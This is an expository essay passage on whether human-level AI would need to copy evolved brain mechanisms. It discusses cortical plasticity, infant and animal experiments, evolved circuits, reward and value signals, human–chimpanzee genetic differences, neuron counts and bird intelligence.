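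Makin and Krakauer offer the same explanation for a classic experiment on kittens. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut for several months from shortly after birth, then found that nearly all the neurons they recorded in visual cortex responded only to the other eye. In normal cats most of these neurons respond to both eyes, so the open eye's existing connections could simply have grown stronger. Textbooks instead describe the open eye as taking over the closed eye's territory.

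Early brain damage is a harder test of the idea that the cortex is one general learner, because the damaged brain has a strong need to reassign tissue. Some children who lose language areas in the left hemisphere around birth go on to speak normally, using the matching areas on the right. Byrnes takes such recoveries as a sign that human intelligence needs only some of the cortex's complexity. But the right-hemisphere areas already help with language in most people, and damage to them around birth can impair language too. Strokes at this age also often cause lasting problems in movement and thinking. If any piece of young cortex could learn any task, children should recover better, and language should sometimes move to unrelated areas. A defender of the general-learner view can answer that unrelated areas lack the right connections. This is plausible, but it makes the layout of connections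 an important part of the evolved design.

### Areas that form before experience

Cannell concedes that anatomists find the same areas in the same places in every human brain, and that this seems to strongly favour the modular account. Part of this layout exists before the senses have had much input. Makin and Krakauer point to the cortex's map of the body, which is largely in place at birth even though a fetus has had little to touch.

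Chemical signals help determine where each area of the cortex forms. Early in development, cells at the front of the embryonic cortex release a protein called FGF8, which becomes more dilute towards the back, so its concentration indicates a cell's rough position. In *Neocortex patterning by the secreted signaling molecule FGF8* (2001), Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove changed this signal in mouse embryos. Extra FGF8 at the front pushed the boundaries between areas backwards. A second source at the back caused some mice to grow a partial duplicate of the area that receives signals from the whiskers.

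Genes therefore help to place the areas, but a few gradients can set out a large map with little genetic code, much as two coordinates can specify any point on a page. In the ferrets, auditory cortex developed a visual map, so an area's position doesn't fix everything it does. Areas could also form in the same places in everyone because their inputs arrive in the same places, as fibres from the eyes do. Selection would also favour putting areas that exchange many signals close together, because that shortens the fibres between them. None of this requires each area to have its own learning algorithm.

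Cell atlases, which classify neurons by the genes they use, give a more direct comparison. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), Tasic, Yao and colleagues sorted 23,822 cells from a visual area and a motor area of the mouse cortex into 133 types. Nearly all the inhibitory neuron types, which mostly act on nearby cells, appeared in both areas, but most of the excitatory types, which carry nearly all the long-distance signals, appeared in only one. In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), Jorstad, Close and colleagues found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all eight human areas they compared, but in proportions that varied considerably. Primary visual cortex differed most from the other areas and had some specialised inhibitory neurons of its own.

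Byrnes expects something like a shared set of parts in different proportions across the cortex, and he can count the proportions as hyperparameters. But almost any difference between areas could count as a hyperparameter, which makes the uniform account hard to test. Estimating how much information the differences contain is more useful than deciding what to call them. If each of 180 areas had 100 settings of its own, and each setting took 8 bits, the total would be 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The genome could easily hold this much. An engineer would find it much harder to discover 18,000 settings by experiment, unless many values worked about equally well. Byrnes expects that researchers could copy such settings from published neuroscience, but this would work only if neuroscientists can measure the ones that matter.

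### What infants and face-deprived monkeys know

Psychologists have run experiments with infants that test McCarthy's claim that children never have to discover persistent objects. Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have a few systems of core knowledge, covering subjects such as objects, agents and number. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the hidden box stood, as if they expected the box to stop it. Critics have since argued that infants look longer at some displays for simpler reasons, such as how familiar the motion is.

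Byrnes asks three questions about any such result: whether the effect is real, whether the infant could have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. Some famous effects may not be real. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music can also prompt newborns to stick out their tongues. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007) that infants of six and ten months preferred a puppet-like shape that had helped another shape to one that had hindered it. But *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Lucca and colleagues, repeated a test of this kind across 37 laboratories and found no reliable preference.

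Learning is hard to rule out because infants get so much experience so early. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds. Four-month-olds who watch a rod move behind a block seem to expect a single rod, while newborns in the standard version of this test seem to see two separate pieces. Learning or maturing eyes and brains could explain that change, but either way it is harder to argue that the whole idea of an object is present from birth.

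Experiments on chicks avoid this problem because experimenters can control everything a chick sees from hatching. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised some chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped to a different place whenever they were out of sight. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal ones, but when tested, they still behaved as if hidden objects stayed put. A learner that picked up only the regularities around it should have learned the opposite, so this is strong evidence for an innate prior in chicks. It is weaker evidence about the human cortex, because a chick is far more independent at hatching than a baby is at birth and has no six-layered cortex.

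Two studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces seem to conflict. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months by having their caretakers wear masks. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they preferred them to pictures of objects and could tell similar faces apart. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three monkeys similarly and then scanned their brains. Normal monkeys have patches of cortex that respond most strongly to faces, in much the same places in each animal. The deprived monkeys had no face patches, but they did have patches for hands, which they had seen often and liked to look at.

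These results are compatible if the early attraction to faces comes from outside the cortex. It would make a normal infant look at faces often, and the cortex would then form face patches from what it saw. Byrnes cites a 1991 review by the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson, who concluded that newborns rely mainly on subcortical circuits for perception and movement. An attraction to faces doesn't explain how Sugita's monkeys told individual faces apart, though they may have used general visual skills learned from objects. The scans are the more important finding for the uniform account, because face patches look like a textbook evolved module, yet they didn't form without experience of faces. Their usual location may also have a simple cause. Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone found that newborn monkeys already have a rough map of the visual field across their visual areas. Face patches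 later form in the parts that handle the centre of gaze, which is where a face falls when a monkey looks at it.

### Activity before the senses work

Neurons in the cortex start firing long before the senses supply much information. The reader who objected to Byrnes's post pointed out that animals whose eyes have never opened already have neurons that respond best to lines at a particular tilt. Sharma and colleagues discuss related experiments in which cats had only one eye open at a time, alternating between the two. The maps of preferred tilt for the two eyes still matched precisely, which led researchers to propose that the cortex has a built-in scaffold of connections for the map.

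Byrnes answers that the cortex could learn from the waves of activity that cross the retina before the eyes open, as if they were images. He also argues that some wiring has to start out random at a small scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and he thinks that is too many for the genome to wire one by one. Later neurons could not use a random mixture until they had learned what it meant. His critic replied that nearby cells in sensory cortex receive similar signals, so evolution could still prepare the next stage even if it left the exact connections to chance. That reply seems right for sensory cortex. It also shows that a learner that trains on self-generated activity differs little from a brain that wires itself, and the critic asked at what point in development the brain is supposed to count as untrained.

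Brain organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, develop without eyes or a womb. In *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* (2025), van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded neurons that repeatedly fired in a structured order, some with rigid timing and others more flexibly. Slices of cortex from newborn mice produced similar sequences, but neurons that the researchers had separated and regrown in a dish did not, so the sequences seem to depend on how the tissue assembles itself. They are good evidence that the cortex doesn't start from a wholly random state, but not evidence of innate knowledge, because an ordered sequence could simply be a convenient starting point for a general learner.

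The timing of the first visual experience matters too. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, Griswold and Van Hooser opened ferrets' eyes too early and later found that neurons responded to an unusually broad range of motion speeds and were more active without a stimulus. Normal visual experience can therefore do harm if it arrives before the cortex is ready, which supports the view of Dupoux and colleagues that development works as a kind of curriculum.

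## Whether instincts and other evolved circuits would have to be copied

Byrnes estimates that about a tenth of the human brain does not learn from scratch, and he thinks this part contains the circuits for instincts. If human intelligence depends on these circuits and engineers have to copy them in detail, reproducing human intelligence could take a very long time, even if the cortex turns out to be simple.

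### Two evolved circuits that resist explanation

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the muscles of the stomach. Neuroscientists know how these neurons connect, but after decades of work they still can't fully explain how even small parts of the system function. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston asked whether such circuits were understandable at all, and the problem has become more complicated since. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and its composition and function can change over time. Byrnes quotes this example from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain* in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, but says he did not check the book's references.

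An electronic circuit shows how selection can produce something this obscure. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which set up a block of 100 logic cells. A computer loaded each design onto the real chip, played it the two tones and scored how much the average output voltage differed between them. Higher-scoring designs left more offspring, with a few random changes. None of the first 50 designs could do the task, but by about generation 4,100 the best one did it perfectly. The run took two to three weeks. Earlier attempts had failed because the score registered only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it.

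The circuit had no clock. Each cell passed on a signal in under 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone took some 20,000 times as long to complete one cycle. Only 32 cells contributed to the result. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Researchers later redrew the circuit as ordinary digital logic, simulated it, and rebuilt it from separate components, but neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit worked.

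Engineers usually understand their designs because they divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another. Thompson's procedure had no such restriction, so any physical effect that raised the score could become part of the design. Natural selection works on brains in the same way. Byrnes expects that neurons have dozens of minor physical effects besides their main signals, and that brains have evolved to use some of them.

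### Writing the function afresh

Byrnes accepts that some of the brain's mechanisms may be impossible to explain in practice, but he denies that this makes human-level AI hard to build. He argues that if a circuit helps an animal, it does so by exploiting some regularity in the animal's surroundings. People can identify that regularity and write ordinary code to exploit it, and the code need not resemble the circuit. For example, the stomatogastric ganglion produces a rhythm, and Byrnes says he could produce one in a single line of Python.

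Thompson's circuit fits this argument well. He remarks that the task would have been trivial with a clock, because a circuit could then time the input. The circuit's method was strange because the chip had no clock.

Cobb's book gives another example. Biologists have argued for more than half a century over two models of how cells in the eye detect movement, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. Even a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's motion circuit, published in 2017, did not settle the argument. An engineer who only wants to detect movement can use either model without knowing which one is right about the eye.

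Byrnes is most confident about the cortex because he thinks it has one overall job, which is to predict events and choose actions that bring reward. Any clever mechanism in it would have to help with that job, so researchers know what kind of explanation to look for. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. A detail of the worm's wiring might be an accident, or it might help in a situation that arises once every five generations, and it would be hard to tell which. Human intelligence is a clearer target because people can list the abilities they want, such as holding a conversation or inventing new technology.

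Byrnes expects human-level AI within perhaps a few decades, though he calls this a gut feeling that he can't justify very well. Many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries. Byrnes suggests they mean explaining every calculation and how neurons carry it out, which he agrees could take that long.

### Artificial ears

Robin Hanson made a related argument about copying a particular person's brain into software, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a system that processes signals has to keep them largely separate from its other physical properties, or irrelevant disturbances would corrupt them. A copy therefore only has to reproduce how each part turns inputs into outputs. For example, 200,000 people at the time had artificial ears that didn't simulate the tissue of a real ear. Hanson added that much of the brain's physical detail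 can't matter for practical purposes, because people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to communicate.

Hanson was answering the writer Timothy Lee, who had pointed out that one computer can imitate another because a written specification defines which details count, while nature provides no specification for the brain. Lee expected small errors in a simulated brain to grow, as they do in weather forecasts. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011), he added that biologists know a great deal about proteins but still could not efficiently predict how they fold. Hanson replied that neither weather nor protein folding exists to process signals, and that a copy of the brain would need only a decent signal-processing model of each type of brain cell.

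Thompson's circuit is a problem for Hanson's premise because it processed signals while relying on physical side effects. But this reliance was limited. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved the final population to a different part of the chip, the design that had been best scored about 7% lower, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Selection tends to remove a design's dependence on conditions that vary while it evolves. Every brain has to grow from scratch and keep working through fevers and injuries, so brains probably depend less on physical side effects than Thompson's circuit did.

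One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that thinking, unlike sensing, does not maintain a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, because its purpose is to find whatever output suits the environment. This difference makes the ear a weaker precedent for the whole mind, but it matters less for Byrnes's argument, because engineers can also specify how outputs should change with experience, as they do when they choose a learning rule. The ear is also an easy case because engineers already knew what an ear was for and could ask the people who used an artificial one how well it worked.

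### What aeroplanes took from birds

Engineers learned from birds but built aeroplanes without copying most of what birds do. According to *Brains planes blimps and algorithms*, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time watching birds and helped to develop simple models of lift, which they tested in wind tunnels and gliders. Earlier observers had seen buzzards glide from horizon to horizon without moving their wings, but few had realised that air also moves up and down. Kokotajlo notes that there is still no comprehensive theory of flapping flight, more than a century after the first aeroplanes.

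He also argues that engineers with more power need less insight. If engines produced 100 times as much power for the same weight, a crude U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip could fly. He thinks more power makes working designs easier to find, although it wouldn't make every design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have failed even with a far better engine. He expects working designs for neural networks to become easier to find too, as the networks get larger and train for longer.

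The Wrights' success supports Byrnes's claim that engineers can reproduce a function without copying the biological mechanism. But lift is easy to measure, and many of the brain's functions are much harder to observe.

### Functions that nobody has specified

An engineer can replace a circuit only after someone has worked out what it contributes. A list of human abilities isn't enough to work this out, because it omits the internal steps behind those abilities. Inventing a new tool might depend on a dozen processes that no psychologist has named. Builders could leave one out without noticing until the machine failed, and even then they might not know what was missing. A powerful learner might develop the missing process for itself, but the builders can't assume it will.

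Byrnes concedes that instincts pose a different difficulty. He is much less sure that the circuits of the brainstem and hypothalamus have useful functions that people can state simply. Suppose an instinctive response helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others. Selection could preserve it for its slight average benefit, but it would have no neat reason behind it, and no short rule would capture exactly when it should occur.

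An engineer can ignore an evolved instinct if it does not contribute to intelligence. A machine that designs computer chips, for example, does not need a human's fear of snakes. An instinct that influences what people learn is harder to ignore, because leaving it out could also remove skills that people build on it.

### Circuits that reward and direct learning

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, made up mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and plans actions. The steering subsystem, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who once worked at Google DeepMind, uses this division in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* to argue that evolution put much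 of the brain's innate detail into the training signals.

An animal can't learn to survive from a signal that arrives only when it dies, so its innate circuits have to reward things that tend to help it survive, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. These signals also have to suit the species. Marblestone suggests that young squirrels may find acorns especially interesting, while human infants attend closely to faces and voices. Two animals with similar learning systems can therefore acquire very different skills.

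These circuits have to respond to ideas that did not exist when they evolved. Marblestone gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). An innate visual system beneath the cortex triggers a flinch when it detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. Other cells learn to predict the flinch from what the cortex represented just before it. They strengthen inputs that improve the prediction and weaken those that don't, much as the digit network adjusts its weights to reduce its error. If the learned concept of a spider helps to predict the flinch, hearing that there is a spider on one's back can produce a similar reaction. The genome has to specify the flinch, a crude trigger for it and a predictor, but not the meaning of the word "spider".

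Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them. The idea would explain how a short genome could produce complicated motives. Patel suggested that a reward function might take only one line of code, so a thousand of them could easily have evolved. At 80 characters a line, they would fill 80 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the 83 megabytes in the larger estimate of constrained DNA. The full amount would be higher, because a rule about small, dark, fast objects also needs a circuit to detect them. Marblestone agreed with Patel that this innate machinery is still complicated.

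Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A circuit that has to work without learning needs neurons that can recognise the right partners, and distinct cell types probably make this possible. A circuit that learns can reuse the same few types across a large area. The finding fits his theory, but those regions also regulate breathing, sleep, temperature and hormones. Many of their unusual cells may do that work and play no part in training the cortex.

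Songbirds provide more direct evidence of an innate training signal. A young male memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that some of his dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a note matches the memorised song, and that the same circuits suppress this signal when he sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even small brains use several specialised training signals. Neither case shows that a general intelligence needs signals as elaborate as those evolution supplied. Marblestone also acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from confirmed.

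### Emotions as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that emotions play a role in human decision-making, and wondered whether evolution had built them into people's value function. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

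A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. In its simplest form:

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

Here s is the present situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, and E is the average over the ways events could unfold, given how the learner usually acts. If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for anything else, V is its chance of winning. Suppose that chance falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when the program carelessly loses a piece. The prediction error is:

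δ = r + V(new position) − V(old position) = 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

The program can learn from this error immediately. Without a value function, it would have to wait for the end of the game and then apply the final result to every move, good or bad. Some dopamine neurons in animals respond much like δ, which is one reason neuroscientists think the brain learns value functions too.

A reward signal differs from a value function, though people often confuse the two. In Byrnes's scheme, innate circuits determine what counts as rewarding, and the brain learns a value function that predicts it. Sutskever suggests that evolution also fixed part of the value function, which people use to judge their prospects. He thinks emotions may be simple enough for researchers to map out, and that this simplicity explains why they still work in a world so different from the one they evolved in. He mentions hunger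 as a possible exception, because it guides people badly when food is abundant.

If emotions are that simple, copying their function might be feasible. But a simple emotion can have a complicated trigger. Shame may feel much the same in every society, yet a scientist can feel it after misdescribing a colleague's theory on a podcast. According to Marblestone, Sutskever has said he knows of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires. Thought Assessors may explain how it does so, since the emotion could be innate while the brain learns most of what triggers it.

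The brain-damage case is weak evidence that emotions are hard-coded. Sutskever was recalling something he had read, and the person he described resembles a well-known patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had damage to the frontal lobe, which is part of the cortex. If this was the man, the case shows that good decisions require the cortex to use emotion, but not how much of that process is innate. It also suggests that a mind can do well on tests while lacking something that everyday decisions require. Sutskever also says that anything a learner can do with a value function, it can do without one, only more slowly. On that view, an evolved value function would affect how quickly human-level AI could be reached more than whether it was possible.

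### Rats and human social instincts

One reader of *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* took Byrnes's argument further, claiming that whatever human intelligence adds to a rat's is probably easier to build than the rat's intelligence itself. The reader thought that a rat needs hundreds or thousands of finely tuned behaviours to survive from birth, but that human intelligence can't be so finely tuned because people learn such a wide range of things.

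Rats rely less on instinct than this suggests. Newborn rats are blind and helpless, and adults learn a good deal. *Underestimating the rat's intelligence* (1996) reviews evidence that rats can judge time and number, recognise individual people and exploit loopholes that experimenters overlooked. If rats already have a capable general learner, what humans add may look easy only because the learner is the hard part. Engineers could skip the rat's instincts, but they would still have to build something like its learner.

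Byrnes also disagreed with part of the claim. He thinks human and rat cortex perform similar calculations, and that many of the innovations that separate the two species lie outside the cortex, especially in human social instincts. He also thinks a human cortex needs signals from older circuits, such as those that mark speech as worth attending to. Marblestone goes further and suggests that such instincts are an important part of how people learn so much. Infants have to make eye contact and attend to the people around them before they can learn skills and knowledge from them. If most of what an adult knows comes from other people, an instinct to learn from the right people could matter as much as a better learning rule.

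Engineers might supply the same guidance more simply. A programmer who gives a machine recordings of speech has already decided that speech matters, so the machine needs no instinct to find it. Simple cues may also be enough for more complicated social learning. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed a computer model with an innate ability to detect one thing setting another in motion. The model uses this ability to learn what hands look like, then uses hands and an innate face detector to learn where people are looking. An infant that started this way would not need an innate description of a hand. The model supports the idea that an engineer could reproduce some of what social instincts contribute without copying their circuits, although it covers only a small part of what a child learns from other people.

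Byrnes thinks builders could reach human-level AI without understanding the social instincts that separate people from rats, including those that make people care about one another. He expects these instincts to be harder to understand than the cortex, but thinks understanding them would be very helpful for giving such a machine the motives its builders want.

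## What changed between apes and humans

Chimpanzees use tools, live in complicated societies and learn from one another, but only the human line went on to build farms, cities and science. The two lines separated recently by evolutionary standards, between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of the simple-learner view argue that this left too little time for evolution to add much new machinery. They conclude that the change from an ape's brain to a human one must have been small, and that it may have been mostly an increase in size.

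### Counting the genetic differences

Nielsen tried to measure the change in bits. In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, he starts from about 125 million base pairs that differ between human and chimpanzee DNA, roughly 4% of the genome. Assuming that half of these affect the brain, he gets:

125 million base pairs × 2 bits = 250 million bits

250 million bits ÷ 2 = 125 million bits for the brain

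That is about 16 megabytes, or 25 million words of English. Nielsen thinks no single person could understand that much, but a group of specialists perhaps could.

His starting figure depends on what counts as a difference. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) gives the example of a 60-letter stretch of DNA in which one letter has changed and the human version has nine extra letters. Two mutations produced these differences, so counting mutations gives 2 out of 60, or 3.3%, while counting every affected letter gives 10 out of 60, or 16.7%.

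Older ape genomes had gaps where the DNA was too repetitive to read. Yoo and colleagues filled nearly all of them, and found that 12.5–27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species. Humans and chimpanzees still differ by about 1.2% if only single-letter changes count, but by around 15% if every unmatched letter does. The next table applies Nielsen's method to each figure, for a genome of 3.1 billion base pairs.

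| What counts as a difference | Share of the genome | Base pairs | Bits for the brain by Nielsen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-letter changes | 1.2% | 37 million | 37 million |
| Nielsen's figure | 4% | 125 million | 125 million |
| Unmatched letters as well | 14.9% | 462 million | 462 million |

The largest figure reveals little about what makes people human. The Panda's Thumb reports that, by a similar count, chimpanzees differ from each other by up to 8.8% and gorillas by up to 13.8%. A reader of *Human and chimp genome comparison* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) put the difference among humans at 3–4%. Some of the DNA also goes unmatched because repetitive sequences are hard to align.

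Counting letters is also a poor measure of description length. If a copying error duplicates a stretch of 100,000 letters, the count rises by 100,000. But the change can be described in fewer than 100 bits, by giving the positions where the stretch starts, where it ends and where the copy went, at about 32 bits each. For scattered single-letter changes, Nielsen's estimate is too low, because his 2 bits give the new letter but not its location. Listing 37 million such changes takes about 9 bits each. He also counts changes on the chimpanzee line, which should be about half the total.

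Most of the remaining changes probably do nothing. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025) write in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* that only a small fraction of the tens of millions of mutations between the species probably matter much to human traits. As a rough estimate, if single-letter changes were spread evenly, about 10.7% of them, or 4 million, would lie in constrained DNA, and about 2 million of those would have arisen on the human line. Recording these at 10 bits each would take 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. The real total should be lower, since selection removes many changes in constrained DNA.

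This calculation misses DNA that became useful only recently. Luo and colleagues looked for such DNA by finding the parts of the genome that changed fastest on the human line. They identified 1,596 regions, which cover 0.05% of the genome, and found that some can increase the activity of genes in the developing brain. But these regions also mutate unusually fast, so rapid change alone doesn't show that they were useful. Claims about individual genes need similar caution. According to Why Evolution Is True, FOXP2 was once famous as "the language gene", until later work found that its apparently rapid evolution in humans was an artefact.

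The speed at which selection can add information also limits how large the change could have been. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), Robert Worden argued that selection adds only a fraction of a bit per generation to the design of the brain. He concluded that human and chimpanzee brains differ by at most 5 kilobytes of design information. At 25 years per generation, six million years is 240,000 generations, so his limit is about one bit every six generations. He thought 5 kilobytes was too little for an innate language faculty unless that faculty relied heavily on older primate abilities.

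Worden's limit may be too strict. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), David MacKay showed that a sexually reproducing population can gain information much faster than an asexual one, because mating combines useful mutations from different parents. Even 2.5 megabytes would have room for 250 mechanisms of ten kilobytes each. The genome comparison therefore suggests that the change was small relative to the whole genome, but doesn't rule out a lot of new machinery.

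### More neurons on the primate pattern

If the change was mostly scale, a human brain should look like an enlarged version of other primate brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting the neurons in samples. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* compares the human brain's 86 billion neurons with an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

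Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so brain weight rises much faster than the number of neurons. In primates, the two rise almost in proportion. Herculano-Houzel calculated in *The human brain in numbers* (2009) that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, as expected for a primate with that many neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the human cortex has the expected volume, and that the ratio of neurons in the cortex to those in the rest of the brain is normal for a primate.

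An increase of this kind needs few new instructions, and an engineer would call it a change of hyperparameters. If every stem cell in the developing brain splits into two stem cells, one extra round of division doubles the eventual number of neurons. Going from 28 billion neurons to 86 billion would take fewer than two extra rounds. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* attributes the human brain's size mainly to the fetal growth rate continuing into early infancy, after changes in how a few regulatory genes work.

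The neuron counts are less precise than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men, which support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. Another team used the same method on five women's brains, and the results support an average between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely warns against building scaling laws on such figures. Even 61 billion is more than twice the estimate for chimpanzees, so humans almost certainly have far more neurons than other apes, but it is less certain that they fall exactly on the primate line.

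The total number of neurons doesn't predict ability across all mammals. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. The human cortex has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, although estimates for individual brains range from 7 to 32 billion.

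Whales are a bigger problem for the idea that cortical neurons explain human achievement. Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex. They used a different counting method, so the comparison is rough. Whales also have no hands, so they could not build much technology however clever they were. If the estimate is right, a large cortex may be necessary for science but isn't enough.

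### Genes and neurons that differ in people

Yoo and colleagues list several human-specific genes that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including NOTCH2NL, SRGAP2C and ARHGAP11B (a copy of ARHGAP11). All arose when copying errors duplicated parts of older genes.

NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B both seem to increase the number of neurons. *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Affect Notch Signaling and Cortical Neurogenesis* (Fiddes et al., 2018) found that NOTCH2NL delays when stem cells turn into neurons, which gives them more time to divide. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset* (Heide et al., 2020) reported that fetuses of marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, grew a larger cortex with more folds when given ARHGAP11B. Earlier work had traced the gene's effect to a single changed DNA letter, which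 gives its protein a different ending. That change takes only a few dozen bits to describe, so the length of a genetic change doesn't reliably indicate the size of its effect.

The human gene SRGAP2C affects how many connections neurons receive. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) gave the gene to mice. Some of the mice's cortical neurons received more connections from other parts of the cortex, and the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. Evolution therefore changed the number of connections as well as the number of neurons. The number of connections can still count as a hyperparameter, and a mouse brain could use the extra connections without any other human gene.

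Individual human neurons may also be unusual. Gidon and colleagues found that some branches of human cortical neurons respond most strongly to a moderate input and more weakly to a larger one (*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, 2020). In principle, this lets a single neuron respond to either of two signals but not to both together, a calculation that normally takes a small network. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues compared one class of neuron in ten mammals (*Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics*, 2021). In nine of them, the same rule related a neuron's size to how easily electric current crosses its membrane, but human neurons let through less current than the rule predicted.

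Neither team tested chimpanzees, so these features could be older than the human line. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (2023) compared humans directly with other apes and found smaller differences. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar types of cell in the one area of the cortex it examined, and only a few hundred genes were active in a distinctively human pattern. These differences are more than a change of scale, but they don't suggest a new kind of circuit. However, gene activity is an indirect measure of wiring, and a new circuit could use familiar cells.

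### Intelligence in birds

Birds are useful for comparison because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. They have no six-layered cortex, yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and scrub jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago.

Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, pack their neurons much more tightly than mammals do. This explains how such small heads can hold enough neurons for intelligent behaviour. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams and a rhesus monkey's about 87. But the macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex and some neighbouring structures, while the monkey has about 1.7 billion in its cortex. This agrees with the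 idea that the number of forebrain neurons matters more than brain size.

Birds and mammals seem to have evolved many of the relevant circuits separately. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) traced the development of sensory circuits in chicks, mice and geckos, and found that neurons with equivalent functions formed at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while many of their excitatory neurons have diverged.

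These results suggest that evolution could produce capable brains in more than one way, and they are good evidence that a six-layered sheet like the mammalian cortex is not essential. They are also less vulnerable to the problem that people could only find themselves in a lineage where intelligence evolved. If several arrangements of neurons work, engineers have more than one target and should not need to copy the details of the cortex.

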